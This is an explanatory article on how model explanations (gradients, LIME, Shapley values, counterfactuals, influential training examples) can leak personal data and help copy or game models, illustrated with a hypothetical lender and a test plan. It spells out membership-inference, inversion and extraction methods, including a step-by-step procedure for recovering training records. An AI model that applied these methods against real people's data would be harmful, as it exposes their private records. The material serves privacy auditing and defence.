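# When explainability, privacy and security requirements work against each other in AI systems

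## What explanation, privacy and security each ask of a model

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer fits to past examples, called training data. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such models to help make decisions about people, and they usually face several requirements at once: they should be able to give reasons for a decision (explainability), keep the model from leaking personal data (privacy), and protect it against attempts to steal or trick it (security). Researchers have studied these requirements for years, but mostly one at a time, as Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) observe in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) examined every pairing of five desirable properties of AI systems and found documented cases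 in each where one property harmed the other.

Explanation can conflict with privacy and security because a model is built from people's data, and an explanation is extra output from that model. The more a system outputs, the more information an outsider can use.

### A lender and a refused applicant

A hypothetical lender has records on 50,000 past customers, showing what each one earned and owed when the loan began and whether they repaid it. It used these records to train a neural network, a kind of model with very many parameters, that scores each new applicant from 0 to 100. The lender approves applicants who score 60 or above. It must give refused applicants reasons, as credit law often requires, and it must protect its customers' data. It also wants to keep the network secret. A rival with a copy could avoid the cost of collecting 50,000 loan histories, and a dishonest broker who knew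 where the cutoff for approval lay could tell clients which figure to slightly misstate.

Ruth applies and scores 52. Four features (the separate facts that go into the score) are enough to show what she might receive, though a real lender would use dozens. All the figures are made up.

| Feature | Ruth's value | Gradient | LIME weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | +0.8 per €100 | +0.8 per €100 | −5 |
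| Monthly debt payments | €900 | −1.2 per €100 | −1.1 per €100 | −3 |
| Missed payments, last two years | 2 | −5 each | −4.5 each | −9 |
| Years with current employer | 8 | +0.5 per year | +0.5 per year | +1 |

The last three columns are feature attributions, which are explanations that give each input feature a number for its influence on one output. Ruth receives them through an explanation interface, which is any channel a system uses to give reasons for its outputs. In her case, the interface is a letter and a web page.

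The gradient consists of the slopes of the score at Ruth's exact position, one for each feature. Another €100 of monthly income, for example, would raise her score by about 0.8 points. From the gradient, Ruth can learn how the model responds to small changes in her features, which she can't learn from a bare refusal. If the model were only a weighted sum of the features, the slopes would be the weights, and one gradient would reveal them all. Some tools multiply each slope by the applicant's own value for that feature before showing it. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, point out that this hides nothing from a person who knows the input, since that person can divide by the same values to recover the slopes. Two common variants are Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, and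 SmoothGrad, which averages them over copies of the input with random noise added.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many slightly altered versions of Ruth's application, runs each through the network, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, giving the most influence to the versions closest to the original. The formula's weights are the explanation. In effect, Ruth gets a small copy of the model that works only for applications similar to hers.

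Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the payoff is the −16-point gap between Ruth's score and the average customer's score of 68, and it is divided among her four features. The software starts from the average, fills in Ruth's features one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the score. Because the order can affect these changes, it averages them over all 24 possible orders. The resulting shares always add up to the gap (−5 − 3 − 9 + 1 = −16). They show Ruth how her own figures move her score away from the average, so they also depend on which records the lender used as the reference.

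Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, gives a similar input that would have received a different decision. For Ruth, this might be an income of €2,800 and debt payments of €500. If the slopes in the table hold over that range, these changes add 3.2 and 4.8 points and bring her score to exactly 60. This is probably the most useful answer for somebody who wants a loan next year. It also reveals a point on the approval line, which a refusal alone does not.

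Another kind of explanation uses influential training examples. The software estimates how much each past customer's record contributed to Ruth's score and returns the records that mattered most, such as that of a man with a similar income and two missed payments who never repaid. This explanation reveals other people's data directly, so no one has to infer it.

The lender could avoid all these add-ons by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. Ferry and colleagues treat this as the main alternative to explaining a complicated model after the fact. But the rules are the whole model, so a lender that gives them to applicants can't keep the model secret.

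### Whose data, and which attack

Karl borrowed from the lender six years ago and paid the money back. His data is a training record because it was used to build the model. Ruth's data is an explained record because the lender is explaining its decision about her. An explained record need not be in the training data, but if Karl applies again, his record will be both. The model is a third asset, and it belongs to the lender.

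Membership inference is an attack that works out whether a given record was in a model's training data. An attacker who already holds Karl's details could use it to find out whether the lender trained its model on them. The attack can succeed because models tend to fit their training records somewhat better than other records. If it shows that Karl's record was used, the attacker learns that he once borrowed from this lender. If a hospital had trained a model only on patients with one disease, the attacker would learn a patient's diagnosis.

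Model inversion reconstructs all or part of a private record from a model's outputs or explanations. The record may be Karl's or Ruth's. Suppose the model behaves like a weighted sum, and somebody gets Ruth's letter with its Shapley values but not her application. By submitting their own applications, this person has worked out that each €100 of monthly debt payments lowers the score by 1.2 points and that the average customer pays €650 a month. Ruth's Shapley value for debt is −3 points. Dividing 3 by 1.2 gives 2.5, so she pays €250 more than average, or €900 a month. Her record was never in the training data, so no precaution taken during training could have protected this figure.

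Researchers define "model inversion" differently. Ferry and colleagues call attacks on training data "reconstruction" and say that model inversion often targets the inputs people submit later. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that use explanations, call both model inversion and count inferring one hidden attribute as a partial case. The broader sense suits the lender better, provided the lender always asks whose record is at risk.

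Model extraction copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Oksuz and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, this attacks the owner's confidentiality and not any person's privacy. But a rival with a good copy can run membership inference or model inversion on that copy for as long as it likes, so the lender can't treat extraction as only a trade-secret problem.

Gaming a model is a different security problem from copying it, and someone can do it without a copy. Researchers study it under the name of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the output. A counterfactual explanation is similar because it describes a small change to the input that would change the output. Ruth can use that explanation as advice and pay down her debts, or she can game the model by falsely saying that she has.

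### Differential privacy

An attack that fails is weak comfort, since a better one may come along next year. Differential privacy answers this with a mathematical limit, set by a number called epsilon (ε), on how much any one person's data can change what a computation outputs. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and y and every set of outputs S,

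Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

M is the whole training procedure, which takes customer records and produces a trained network. It must involve randomness, usually added noise, and Pr is the probability over that randomness alone. The datasets x and y are the same except for one person. For example, x might hold all 50,000 customers and y everyone but Karl. S is any set of possible results, such as all networks that would refuse Ruth. e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε makes the requirement stricter.

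Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure, and it has to be very small. A procedure that picked one of the 50,000 customers at random and published that customer's whole file would meet the privacy guarantee with δ at about 1 in 50,000, so the lender should set δ well below that.

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, adding Karl's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 2.72. Since x and y can swap places, it must also multiply that probability by at least 0.37. If training without Karl's record has a 10% chance of producing a network that refuses Ruth, training with it must have between a 3.7% and a 27.2% chance of doing so.

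For membership inference, let S be the set of networks for which the attacker would conclude that Karl was in the training data. The left side of the formula is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the right side contains its false-positive rate. An attacker who wrongly flags only 1% of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) gives guarantees in this form, as the highest true-positive rate any membership attack could reach at a given false-positive rate.

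The value of ε also limits how confident an attacker can become. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives a formula for this limit, which amounts to multiplying the attacker's prior odds by e^ε. With ε at 1, an attacker who starts at 50% can reach 73%, and one who starts at 1% can reach 2.7%. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, draws a comparison with a method that survey interviewers have used since the 1960s for embarrassing yes-or-no questions. Respondents toss a coin and tell the truth on heads. On tails, they toss again and let the second coin decide their answer. The recorded answer is true 75% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

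By the same arithmetic, the guarantee weakens quickly as ε rises. The attacker who began at 50% can reach 52.5% at an ε of 0.1 and 99.97% at an ε of 8. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, note that the literature recommends values below 1 but that practitioners often use higher ones. In response to such concerns, Cyffers argues that ε describes the worst case, and that a large value can be milder than it looks. In Cyffers's example, returning someone's true choice among 3,790 emoji 75% of the time requires an ε of 9.3. The argument is fair for secrets with many possible values, but it is less reassuring about membership, where the answer is yes or no.

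An auditor should also check how the lender's documents define "neighbouring" datasets, because the definition changes the meaning of ε. Pathiraja and Reiter distinguish datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record, as above, from datasets of equal size in which one record differs. Under the first definition, replacing Karl's record with a different version amounts to one removal and one addition, so the factor can reach e², about 7.4. An attacker who knows that Karl is in the data and initially puts the chance that he had missed a payment at 50% could, in the worst case, raise that estimate to 88%.

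Two properties make the definition practical. First, further computation on the output can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the training data again. So if the lender trains its network with differential privacy, Karl's guarantee also covers explanations that use only the network. It doesn't cover explanations that use the data again, such as influential training examples or Shapley values with real customers as the reference. Second, privacy losses add up in a known way. If the lender retrains on the same customers four times with an ε of 1 each time, the total is at most 4.

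Differential privacy does not protect Ruth, because it covers only the records used in training and hers were not among them. Adding noise to the explanation itself could protect her, but Cresswell notes that she would then get different reasons each time she asked. Differential privacy also does not keep the model secret, since a rival can copy a differentially private network by querying it, as with any other network. Nor does it stop people from drawing conclusions about Karl. If the model shows that customers with two missed payments often default, anyone who knows that Karl missed two can apply the pattern to him, and could do so even if he had never been a customer.

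### Where the aims collide

Equal accuracy across groups is another aim, because privacy protection can undermine it. DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy, caps each example's influence and adds noise, which can lower accuracy more for one group than for another. The unequal accuracy cost of a privacy method is the size of that difference.

Most of the mechanisms in the table below come from Cresswell, who deliberately looked for harms and left out cases where two aims help each other. Each is a possible problem to check for, and any of them may be negligible at a particular lender.

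| Conflict | How it comes about | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation against privacy | Explanations depend on the training records and on the explained record, so both can leak. In the other direction, noise that protects training records can make explanations less accurate. | Ruth's letter gives away her debts; a LIME explanation of Karl's record may differ because the model trained on it. |
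| Explanation against security | Slopes and points on the approval line carry more information per query than a yes or no. | A rival needs fewer applications to copy the network, and a broker learns which figure to shade. |
| Privacy against equal accuracy | The cap in DP-SGD cuts most from the records that the model fits worst, often those of small groups. | Scores for recent immigrants, few of whom are past customers, become less reliable than other people's. |
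| Security against privacy | Training a model to withstand altered inputs can increase the influence of single records. In the other direction, DP-SGD can leave a model easier to fool. | The lender hardens the network against shaded figures, and Karl's membership becomes easier to detect. |

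## Planning a test of what explanations reveal

Before the lender tests its explanations, it has to write down what an attacker can see and do. Researchers often use a short label for this, such as white-box, gray-box or black-box, the three categories in slides Vassilev presented in 2025 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs.

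"Black-box" is too vague for a test plan because it doesn't specify the outputs. The lender's web page could show only "approved" or "refused", or it could also show the gradient. Both versions count as black-box because they hide the parameters. But if the model were a weighted sum, one gradient would reveal its weights, as noted earlier, while a rival using the page without gradients would need many applications just to find the boundary between approval and refusal.

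Oksuz and colleagues therefore separate what the attacker knows about the model from what the service returns. They describe each attack by its goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the predictions the attacker sees, how the attacker gets the explanation, any other data the attacker has, and the number of queries. Two results are comparable only if they match on the items that matter for the attack's goal. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction and define an "explainer-only" attacker, who sees explanations but can't query the model. Their example is an institution that publishes Shapley-based explanations of its loan decisions but keeps the scores private.

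### Five routes to an explanation

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies and covers accidental disclosure as well as attacks. The 2026 survey by Oksuz and colleagues is narrower. It covers 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and sorts them into five groups by how the attacker gets the explanation.

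Most often, the service returns the explanation. At the lender, a rival fills in the online form with invented applicants and collects an explanation for each one.

The attacker can also derive an explanation from predictions. Suppose the lender removes the feature attributions from its web page but still shows the score. The rival submits Ruth's figures, then resubmits them with €500 more monthly income. The score rises from 52 to 56, so the rival learns the slope for income that the lender had removed, 0.8 points per €100. If the page shows only the decision, the rival can train a copy of the network on many such decisions and run LIME on the copy.

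Another person's report may leak. For example, Ruth might post her letter on a forum to ask for advice, or the lender might send a batch of letters to an outside firm that checks the model for errors. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) give examples of both kinds in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* and warn that companies and customers may underestimate how sensitive these reports are.

An insider may see explanations that no applicant sees. For example, an analyst at the lender tracing an odd score can calculate how much each past customer's record influenced the network. This calculation requires access to both the training data and the network.

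Finally, the lender may publish a summary of the whole model. This could be a simple decision tree that imitates the network, or a chart with one line per past customer showing how that customer's score would change with income. Müssener and colleagues attacked charts of this kind, in an attack that required seeing them only once. Karl's line would be on the lender's chart, and the lender could not withdraw it after people had saved copies.

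A result for one route is weak evidence about the others. For example, if influence calculations expose Karl to an analyst, it doesn't follow that the web page exposes him to a stranger.

### Who asks, who is explained and who attacks

For each test, the plan should identify the caller, who requests the explanation; the person explained, whose data it describes; and the attacker. One person may fill more than one of these roles.

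A rival who submits invented applicants is both caller and attacker, and the explanation describes nobody real. Someone who types Karl's details into the form to find out whether he was a customer is also both caller and attacker, but Karl is the person explained. This attack needs a form that accepts another person's details, so the lender should check whether its own form does. If Ruth's letter leaks, she is both the caller and the person explained, and the attacker is someone else, possibly a stranger.

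The roles can also change during an attack. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who sends made-up queries to a service to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then applies this to another customer's leaked report. In their experiments, 100 queries were enough to come within about 10% of the true figures on average. At the lender, those queries would look like ordinary applications. The step that harms Ruth would leave no trace on the lender's servers, because the attacker would work from her letter without sending further queries. A test plan that treated the caller as the only person at risk would therefore miss the risk to Ruth.

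### Marginal leakage

Marginal leakage is how much better an attack does with the explanation than without it, everything else held fixed. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

Marginal leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

A is the attack and M is a measure of its success. The attacker sees predictions o and explanations e, already has knowledge K, and can make Q queries. If a lower value of M means a more successful attack, as with an error, the order of subtraction is reversed.

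For example, Ruth pays €900 a month on her debts. Someone who knew nothing about her might guess the average customer's €650 and miss by €250. But her letter also says that the lender refused her, and refused applicants tend to owe more. If they pay €800 a month on average, an attacker who knew only of the refusal would miss by €100. An attacker who also had her Shapley values could work out the exact figure, as shown earlier, so the explanation reduces the error by €100. Comparing it with the €650 guess would overstate its effect by €150.

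The number of queries also matters, because an attacker with enough predictions can learn what an explanation would reveal. An attacker who sees exact scores can estimate Ruth's four slopes with five requests, one for her real figures and one for each altered feature. The gradient gives the same slopes in one request. Its marginal leakage may therefore be large if the attacker can make only one request, but close to zero if the attacker can make five.

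A system can have low marginal leakage and still be unsafe. If the scores alone identify past customers, explanations may add little, but Karl is still exposed. The lender should report the leakage from scores alone and from scores with explanations, as well as the difference.

Many published attack scores don't isolate the explanation's contribution, because the researchers changed several things at once. A new attack may beat an older one through better queries, more data or a stronger attack model. *Please Tell Me More*, a 2024 study of image classifiers by Liu, Wu and colleagues, includes a check that separates these effects. The study's attack alters the parts of a photo that an explanation marks as important and records how fast the model's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photos, the attack used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions behind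 a prediction. It found 5.0% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. An older attack that used only the model's outputs found 0.5% of members, but this tenfold difference alone doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

The researchers then replaced the heat map with blocks of similar pixels and kept the rest of the method. This version, which used no explanations, found 3.9%. The explanation had therefore added 1.1 percentage points, and on three other image collections it added between 0.1 and 1.6. Most of the apparent tenfold increase came from the new method, possibly because it queries the model many times. When the attacker took explanations from their own model, the attack found between 2.2% and 3.7%, depending on the type of explanation. This was less than the 3.9% found without explanations, so the derived explanations didn't help on these photos.

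Müssener and colleagues compare their attacks with random guessing, which is a reasonable baseline for an attacker who sees only explanations. But the lender's applicants always see a decision too, so using that baseline would mean counting what the decision reveals as part of what the explanation reveals. The lender could copy a better design from *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026), which tests the same kind of membership attack with and without counterfactual explanations. On brain-signal recordings, the attack's accuracy was 58% without the explanations and 77% with them.

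### Measures, and what an average hides

A membership attack usually gives each record a suspicion score and flags every record above a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more members but also flags more non-members. AUC (area under the curve) summarizes this trade-off over all possible cutoffs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

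*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses two hypothetical attacks to show how averages mislead. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is equally accurate for everyone. Among the lender's 50,000 past customers, the first would expose 50 people with certainty, and the second would expose nobody.

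They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead. This is the share of real members that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only a small share of non-members, such as 1% or 0.1%. One simple attack in their experiments had 60% accuracy but was good only at recognizing non-members, and it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The choice of measure can also change how much explanations appear to reveal. Liu and colleagues reran an earlier explanation-based attack on CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM. Its AUC was 0.843, compared with 0.718 for an attack on outputs alone, but its true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives was only 0.6%, compared with 0.5%. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats results at low false-positive rates as primary and the full AUC as supplementary, which is now common practice.

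Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many test records. With 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% is one person. With 10,000, it is ten people, which still gives only a rough estimate, while a rate of 1% is 100 people and gives a much steadier one. The true-positive rate is an average over members, and Oksuz and colleagues note that unusual records often leak more than typical ones, so they ask for results by type of record. If an attack selects vulnerable people before it starts, they also ask what share of people it covers and how the attacker could have chosen them.

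The usual measure of model extraction is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same output as the original. The lender should plot fidelity against the number of queries, because explanations often help a copier mainly by letting it use fewer queries. The lender should also include a baseline, since if it approves 80% of applicants, a copy that approves everyone has a fidelity of 80%. A copy may also match the network on typical applicants and fail on rare ones, so when a tester claims full recovery, Oksuz and colleagues favour an additional check on inputs spread evenly over the whole range. They also recommend stating what counts as a query, because one request for a LIME explanation can make the server run the network many times.

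Reconstruction error measures how far an attacker's estimates are from the true private values. For Ruth, it could be the average error across her income, debts, missed payments and years of employment, with all four put on a common scale. That average could be large even if the attacker had worked out her missed payments exactly, so the lender should report the error for each feature separately, along with the share of applicants for whom the estimate was close.

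### The lender's test plan

The live network is hard to use for the membership test because it was trained on all 50,000 past customers. Newer customers could serve as non-members, but they may differ from older ones for reasons such as inflation, and an attack could detect that difference. The lender instead splits the 50,000 records at random. It trains a test copy of the network on 20,000, holds out 10,000 as non-members, and gives the other 20,000 to the team playing the attacker. A network trained on fewer records will probably fit each one more closely, so the test may overstate the live network's leakage.

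The plan's rows follow the ten items that Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to report. The lender chose the budgets and cutoffs itself.

| Item to report | Test 1: was Karl a customer? | Test 2: what are Ruth's figures? | Test 3: can a rival copy the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset and attack output | Training records; a yes or no for each person | Explained records; an estimate of each feature | The network; a working copy |
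| Knowledge of the model, and predictions seen | Type of network known, parameters hidden; exact score | Parameters hidden; exact scores for the attacker's own queries, only the refusal for Ruth | Parameters hidden; exact score |
| Explanation and route | LIME weights, returned by the web page | Shapley values, from a leaked letter | LIME weights and a counterfactual, returned by the web page |
| Caller, person explained, attacker | Attacker, Karl, attacker | Ruth, Ruth, a stranger who has also made practice queries | Rival, invented applicants, rival |
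| Attacker's other data | 20,000 records from the same population | Run once with those 20,000 records and once with none | Realistic range of each feature |
| Queries | 10 per person tested; internal network runs logged | 100 practice queries; none about Ruth | Up to 1,000; internal network runs logged |
| Baseline without explanations | Same attack and budget, scores only | Same attack and budget, with scores and the refusal but no Shapley values | Same attack and budget, scores only |
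| Measures | True-positive rate at 1% and 0.1% false positives; AUC as a supplement | Error for each feature; share of estimates within 5% | Fidelity after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries |
| Breakdown of results | By customer group; unusual records separately | By feature and applicant group | Typical applicants, evenly spread inputs, and cases near the cutoff |
| Protections tested, and what stays open | None yet; insider access and published charts untested | None yet; other types of explanation in letters untested | None yet; gaming by a broker needs its own test |

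## Testing whether explanations reveal personal data

Test 1 in the lender's plan checks whether explanations expose Karl as a past customer, and Test 2 checks whether Ruth's letter reveals her figures. Researchers have published attacks of both kinds since 2019. Studies up to 2024 explain how the attacks work, but stronger attacks have since overturned some of their reassuring results.

### Membership from feature attributions, 2019–2024

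Shokri and colleagues based their attack on a single number. The attacker submits a person's record, receives the gradient, and calculates its variance, which measures how widely the slopes are spread:

Var(φ) = (φ₁ − m)² + (φ₂ − m)² + … + (φₙ − m)²

Here φ₁ to φₙ are the slopes for the n features, and m is their average. If the variance is at or below a chosen cutoff, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

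Ruth's four slopes were +0.8, −1.2, −5 and +0.5, which gives a variance of about 21. Suppose somebody types Karl's details into the form and gets slopes of +0.2, −0.3, −1 and +0.1. Their variance is about 0.9. With a cutoff of 5, the attacker would flag Karl as a past customer and pass over Ruth. (A real attacker would first put the features on a common scale, so that missed payments didn't swamp the rest.)

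The signal comes from each record's distance to the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the decision flips. Training brings the network's outputs for the training records close to the known outcomes, which tends to push the boundary away from those records. Slopes become shallower with distance from the boundary. Many networks produce a probability p by squeezing an internal total into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of p for any feature is then p(1 − p) times the slope of that total. This multiplier falls from 0.25 at the boundary, where p is 0.5, to about 0.01 where p is 0.99. If nothing else changes, the slopes shrink by a factor of 25 and their variance by a factor of more than 600.

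A low variance therefore suggests that a record lies far from the boundary, as training records often do. Inferring that the record was in the training data can easily be a mistake, since an applicant with a high income and no debts lies far from the boundary whether or not she has ever borrowed from this lender.

The attacker also needs a cutoff. Shokri and colleagues obtained one from shadow models, which an attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records trained a shadow model, they can pick the cutoff that best separates those records from others. With three shadow models, the attack did nearly as well as with the best possible cutoff.

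The researchers tried this on six datasets, always with equal numbers of members and non-members. It worked on shopping histories with 600 yes-or-no features and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170 features. It failed on two photo collections, where the variance differs greatly from one photo to the next. It also failed on the two datasets most like the lender's: US census records, from which a network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and records of diabetic patients, from which a network predicted readmission to hospital.

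The networks' accuracy helps to explain these results. The shopping network was right about 100% of its training records but only 75% of new ones, whereas the census network was right about 85% of both. When a network fits its training records no better than other records, an attacker has little basis for telling them apart. The lender can therefore start by comparing accuracy on training records with accuracy on held-out ones, although a few people can still be badly exposed when the average gap is small. The number of features also mattered. In artificial data, the size of the slopes had almost no relation to membership with up to about 100 features, but a relation appeared at 1,000 to 10,000.

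Shokri and colleagues also gave an attacker the explanation, the prediction and the loss (a measure of how far the prediction is from the true outcome) together. This attacker did no better than one who had only the most useful of the three, so on those datasets explanations added nothing for an attacker who already knew the loss. Explanations could still help an attacker when a lender hides its scores, because the slopes would partly replace the missing information.

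Attacks using LIME and SmoothGrad explanations did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspected that such methods might be safe in general, because they query the model on unnatural inputs, where its behaviour reveals little about the training records. The evidence on LIME was weak, though. To save computing time, they tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records, and even the gradient attack failed against such models on the shopping data.

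The failure on photos turned out to depend on the attack. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, replaced the single cutoff with a separate comparison for each photo. They trained some models with the photo and some without it, and recorded the variance v of the explanation each time. They then calculated how much better the target model's variance fitted the first group than the second:

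Λ = p(v | photo in the training data) ÷ p(v | photo not in the training data)

A large Λ is evidence of membership. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, the single cutoff found 1.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, about what guessing would find. The new version found 12.0%, although the AUC rose only from 0.56 to 0.61. The explanations in these tests were slopes multiplied by pixel values. Adding up the absolute values of the attributions instead of taking their variance raised the figure to 15.6%, compared with 9.5% for a strong attack on the loss. When the explanations were approximate Shapley values, the variance attack found only 1.8%. If an attack with one cutoff for everybody fails, the lender still can't conclude that its explanations don't reveal membership.

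Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack by Liu and colleagues described earlier achieved AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931 on CIFAR-100 across seven kinds of explanation. The explanations account for only part of that success, because a version of the attack without them also did much better than older attacks. Oksuz and colleagues also describe an attack by Ma and colleagues that needs only the model's decisions. This attack derives its own feature importances and achieves high precision by targeting records that seem especially vulnerable, so it covers few people.

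### Training records returned as explanations

An explanation by influential training examples shows the k training records with the largest influence on a prediction, so it reveals those records directly. A record's influence is the change in the model's loss on that prediction when the model is retrained without the record.

Some explanations show the training records that most influenced a prediction. A training record often strongly influences the prediction for itself, so an attacker can submit a person's details and check whether that person's record appears in the explanation. If it does, the attacker knows for certain that the record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues tested this with explanations that showed the five most influential records. The share of training records that appeared in their own explanations was 63% in hospital data, 24% in a set of dog and fish photos,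 and 21% in census data.

They also tried to recover the whole training set without knowing anybody in it. Random queries soon stall, because a few peculiar records, such as mislabelled ones, dominate the explanations for most inputs. Their method gets around this in three steps:

1. The attacker queries a random point and receives the most influential record.
2. By querying nearby points, the attacker works out how that record's influence changes, and from this where it falls to zero.
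3. The attacker queries a point in the zero-influence region, so that a different record comes back, and repeats the process.

Each recovered record narrows the region left to search by one dimension, so the number of features limits how many records the method is guaranteed to find. It recovered 1,790 of 1,800 dog and fish photos (99.4%), which had 2,048 features each. It recovered only about 92 of 2,000 census records (4.6%), which had 104 features each, and about 81 of 2,000 hospital records (4.0%), which had 127.

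A second method, submitting each recovered record as the next query, was also limited. In the census data, about 1,570 of the 2,000 records never appeared among the top five for any training record, so querying with recovered records could not reveal them.

These experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler model than the lender's network, and training sets of at most 2,000 records. With larger training sets, the share of records returned when their own details were submitted fell slowly, while the number of people exposed rose. Percentages can also understate the harm. With a few dozen features, the zero-influence method might recover only a few dozen of the lender's 50,000 customers, but a stranger would see each one's complete loan history.

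Shokri and colleagues then looked at which records were exposed. Birds made up 0.6% of the dog and fish photos, but 84% of the bird photos appeared in their own top five, compared with 24% of all photos. In the hospital data, the figure was 100% for children under ten, compared with 63% overall, though each training set had only about four such children. In the census data, it was 40% for people labeled Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with 21% overall. This is likely because a model has few examples similar to an unusual record, so it depends more on that record.

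Records from small groups were not always highly exposed. Black people made up 10% of the census data, and only 16% of their records were recovered. For people under 20, only 1% were. Almost nobody that young earned more than $50,000, so age alone nearly determined the prediction and no single young person's record had much influence on it. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They are a good reason for the lender to break down results by group, but they don't establish which groups are most at risk.

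### Membership from counterfactual distance

A counterfactual explanation gives an attacker a more direct measure of distance. Ruth's was that she would be approved if she earned €400 more a month and paid €400 less on her debts, which shows roughly how far she is from approval. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2023) presents a membership attack that uses this distance and needs only one counterfactual per person.

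A network trained on the record of a customer who missed two payments and never repaid probably places him deeper among the refusals than a similar person it did not train on. His counterfactual should therefore require bigger changes to his record. In the simple version of the attack, the attacker measures the size of these changes as a distance and flags anyone whose distance exceeds a cutoff. In the stronger version, the attacker first trains shadow models on other people's data, requests counterfactuals from them, and records the distances to learn what to expect when a record was not in the training data. The attacker then flags people whose distance under the real network would be surprising if it had not trained on their records.

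The experiments used census records, records of diabetic patients, and HELOC, a dataset with 23 features about people with home-equity lines of credit. Each network trained on 5,000 records, and the attacker had another 5,000. The researchers tried three programs for generating counterfactuals, but one found none for the diabetes data, which left eight combinations of dataset and program.

The 2022 version of *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* reports that the stronger attack did best on HELOC with a program called CCHVAE, reaching an AUC of 0.679 and finding 5.13% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With the other two programs on HELOC, it found 1.35% and 3.72%. On the census and diabetes data, it found between 0.95% and 1.59%, close to the 1% that guessing would give. Because the test included only people whom the network refused, the refusal itself didn't help the attacker,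 so guessing is a fair baseline for a web page that shows only decisions and counterfactuals.

With CCHVAE, members also had shorter distances than non-members, the opposite of what the theory predicts. CCHVAE uses a generative model trained on real data so that its counterfactuals look like plausible people. Such models tend to produce outputs closer to their training records than to other records, which probably outweighed the boundary effect. The simple attack, which looked only for long distances, found just 0.16% of members in this setting. An auditor who tested only the expected direction would have missed the leak in the worst case.

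Software can also use a real customer's record as the counterfactual. *Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) warns that explanations drawn from real records increase the risk to people in the training data. It also warns of linkage attacks, in which someone matches details in such an explanation to an identifiable person. The lender should check how its software generates counterfactuals before running any statistical test.

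The privacy risk from a true-positive rate of 5.13% depends on the attacker's list of candidates. Suppose the list contains 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack flags 513 members and 100 non-members, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is 84%.

If only 1% of the candidates are members, a list of 20,000 people contains 200 members and 19,800 non-members. The attack flags about 10 members and 198 non-members, so its precision is only about 5%. In both cases, the attack multiplies the odds of membership by about five. It could do real harm if used by a broker who has good reason to think that half the people on a list borrowed from the lender, but a stranger who used it on names from a phone book would mostly flag people who hadn't.

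False positives matter most when members are rare. If an attack found the same 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its precision on the second list would be about 34%. Test 1 therefore measures both the share of members found and the false-positive rate.

### Membership tests published in 2026

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, ran the broadest test so far, with 15 explanation methods on three image collections. Their attacker trains a shadow model, generates explanations from it for members and non-members, and trains a second model to tell the two sets apart. When attacking the target model, the attacker uses only the explanation. The table shows the percentage of members found for six of the methods at a 0.1% false-positive rate, where guessing would find 0.1%.

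| Explanation method | CIFAR-10 photos | CIFAR-100 photos | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors (a rule naming the features that fix the decision) | 45.4 | 43.3 | 80.8 |
| LIME | 10.3 | 10.5 | 21.5 |
| Shapley values | 5.0 | 11.8 | 28.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9 | 16.4 | 43.5 |
| Gradient, ignoring plus and minus signs | 5.2 | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

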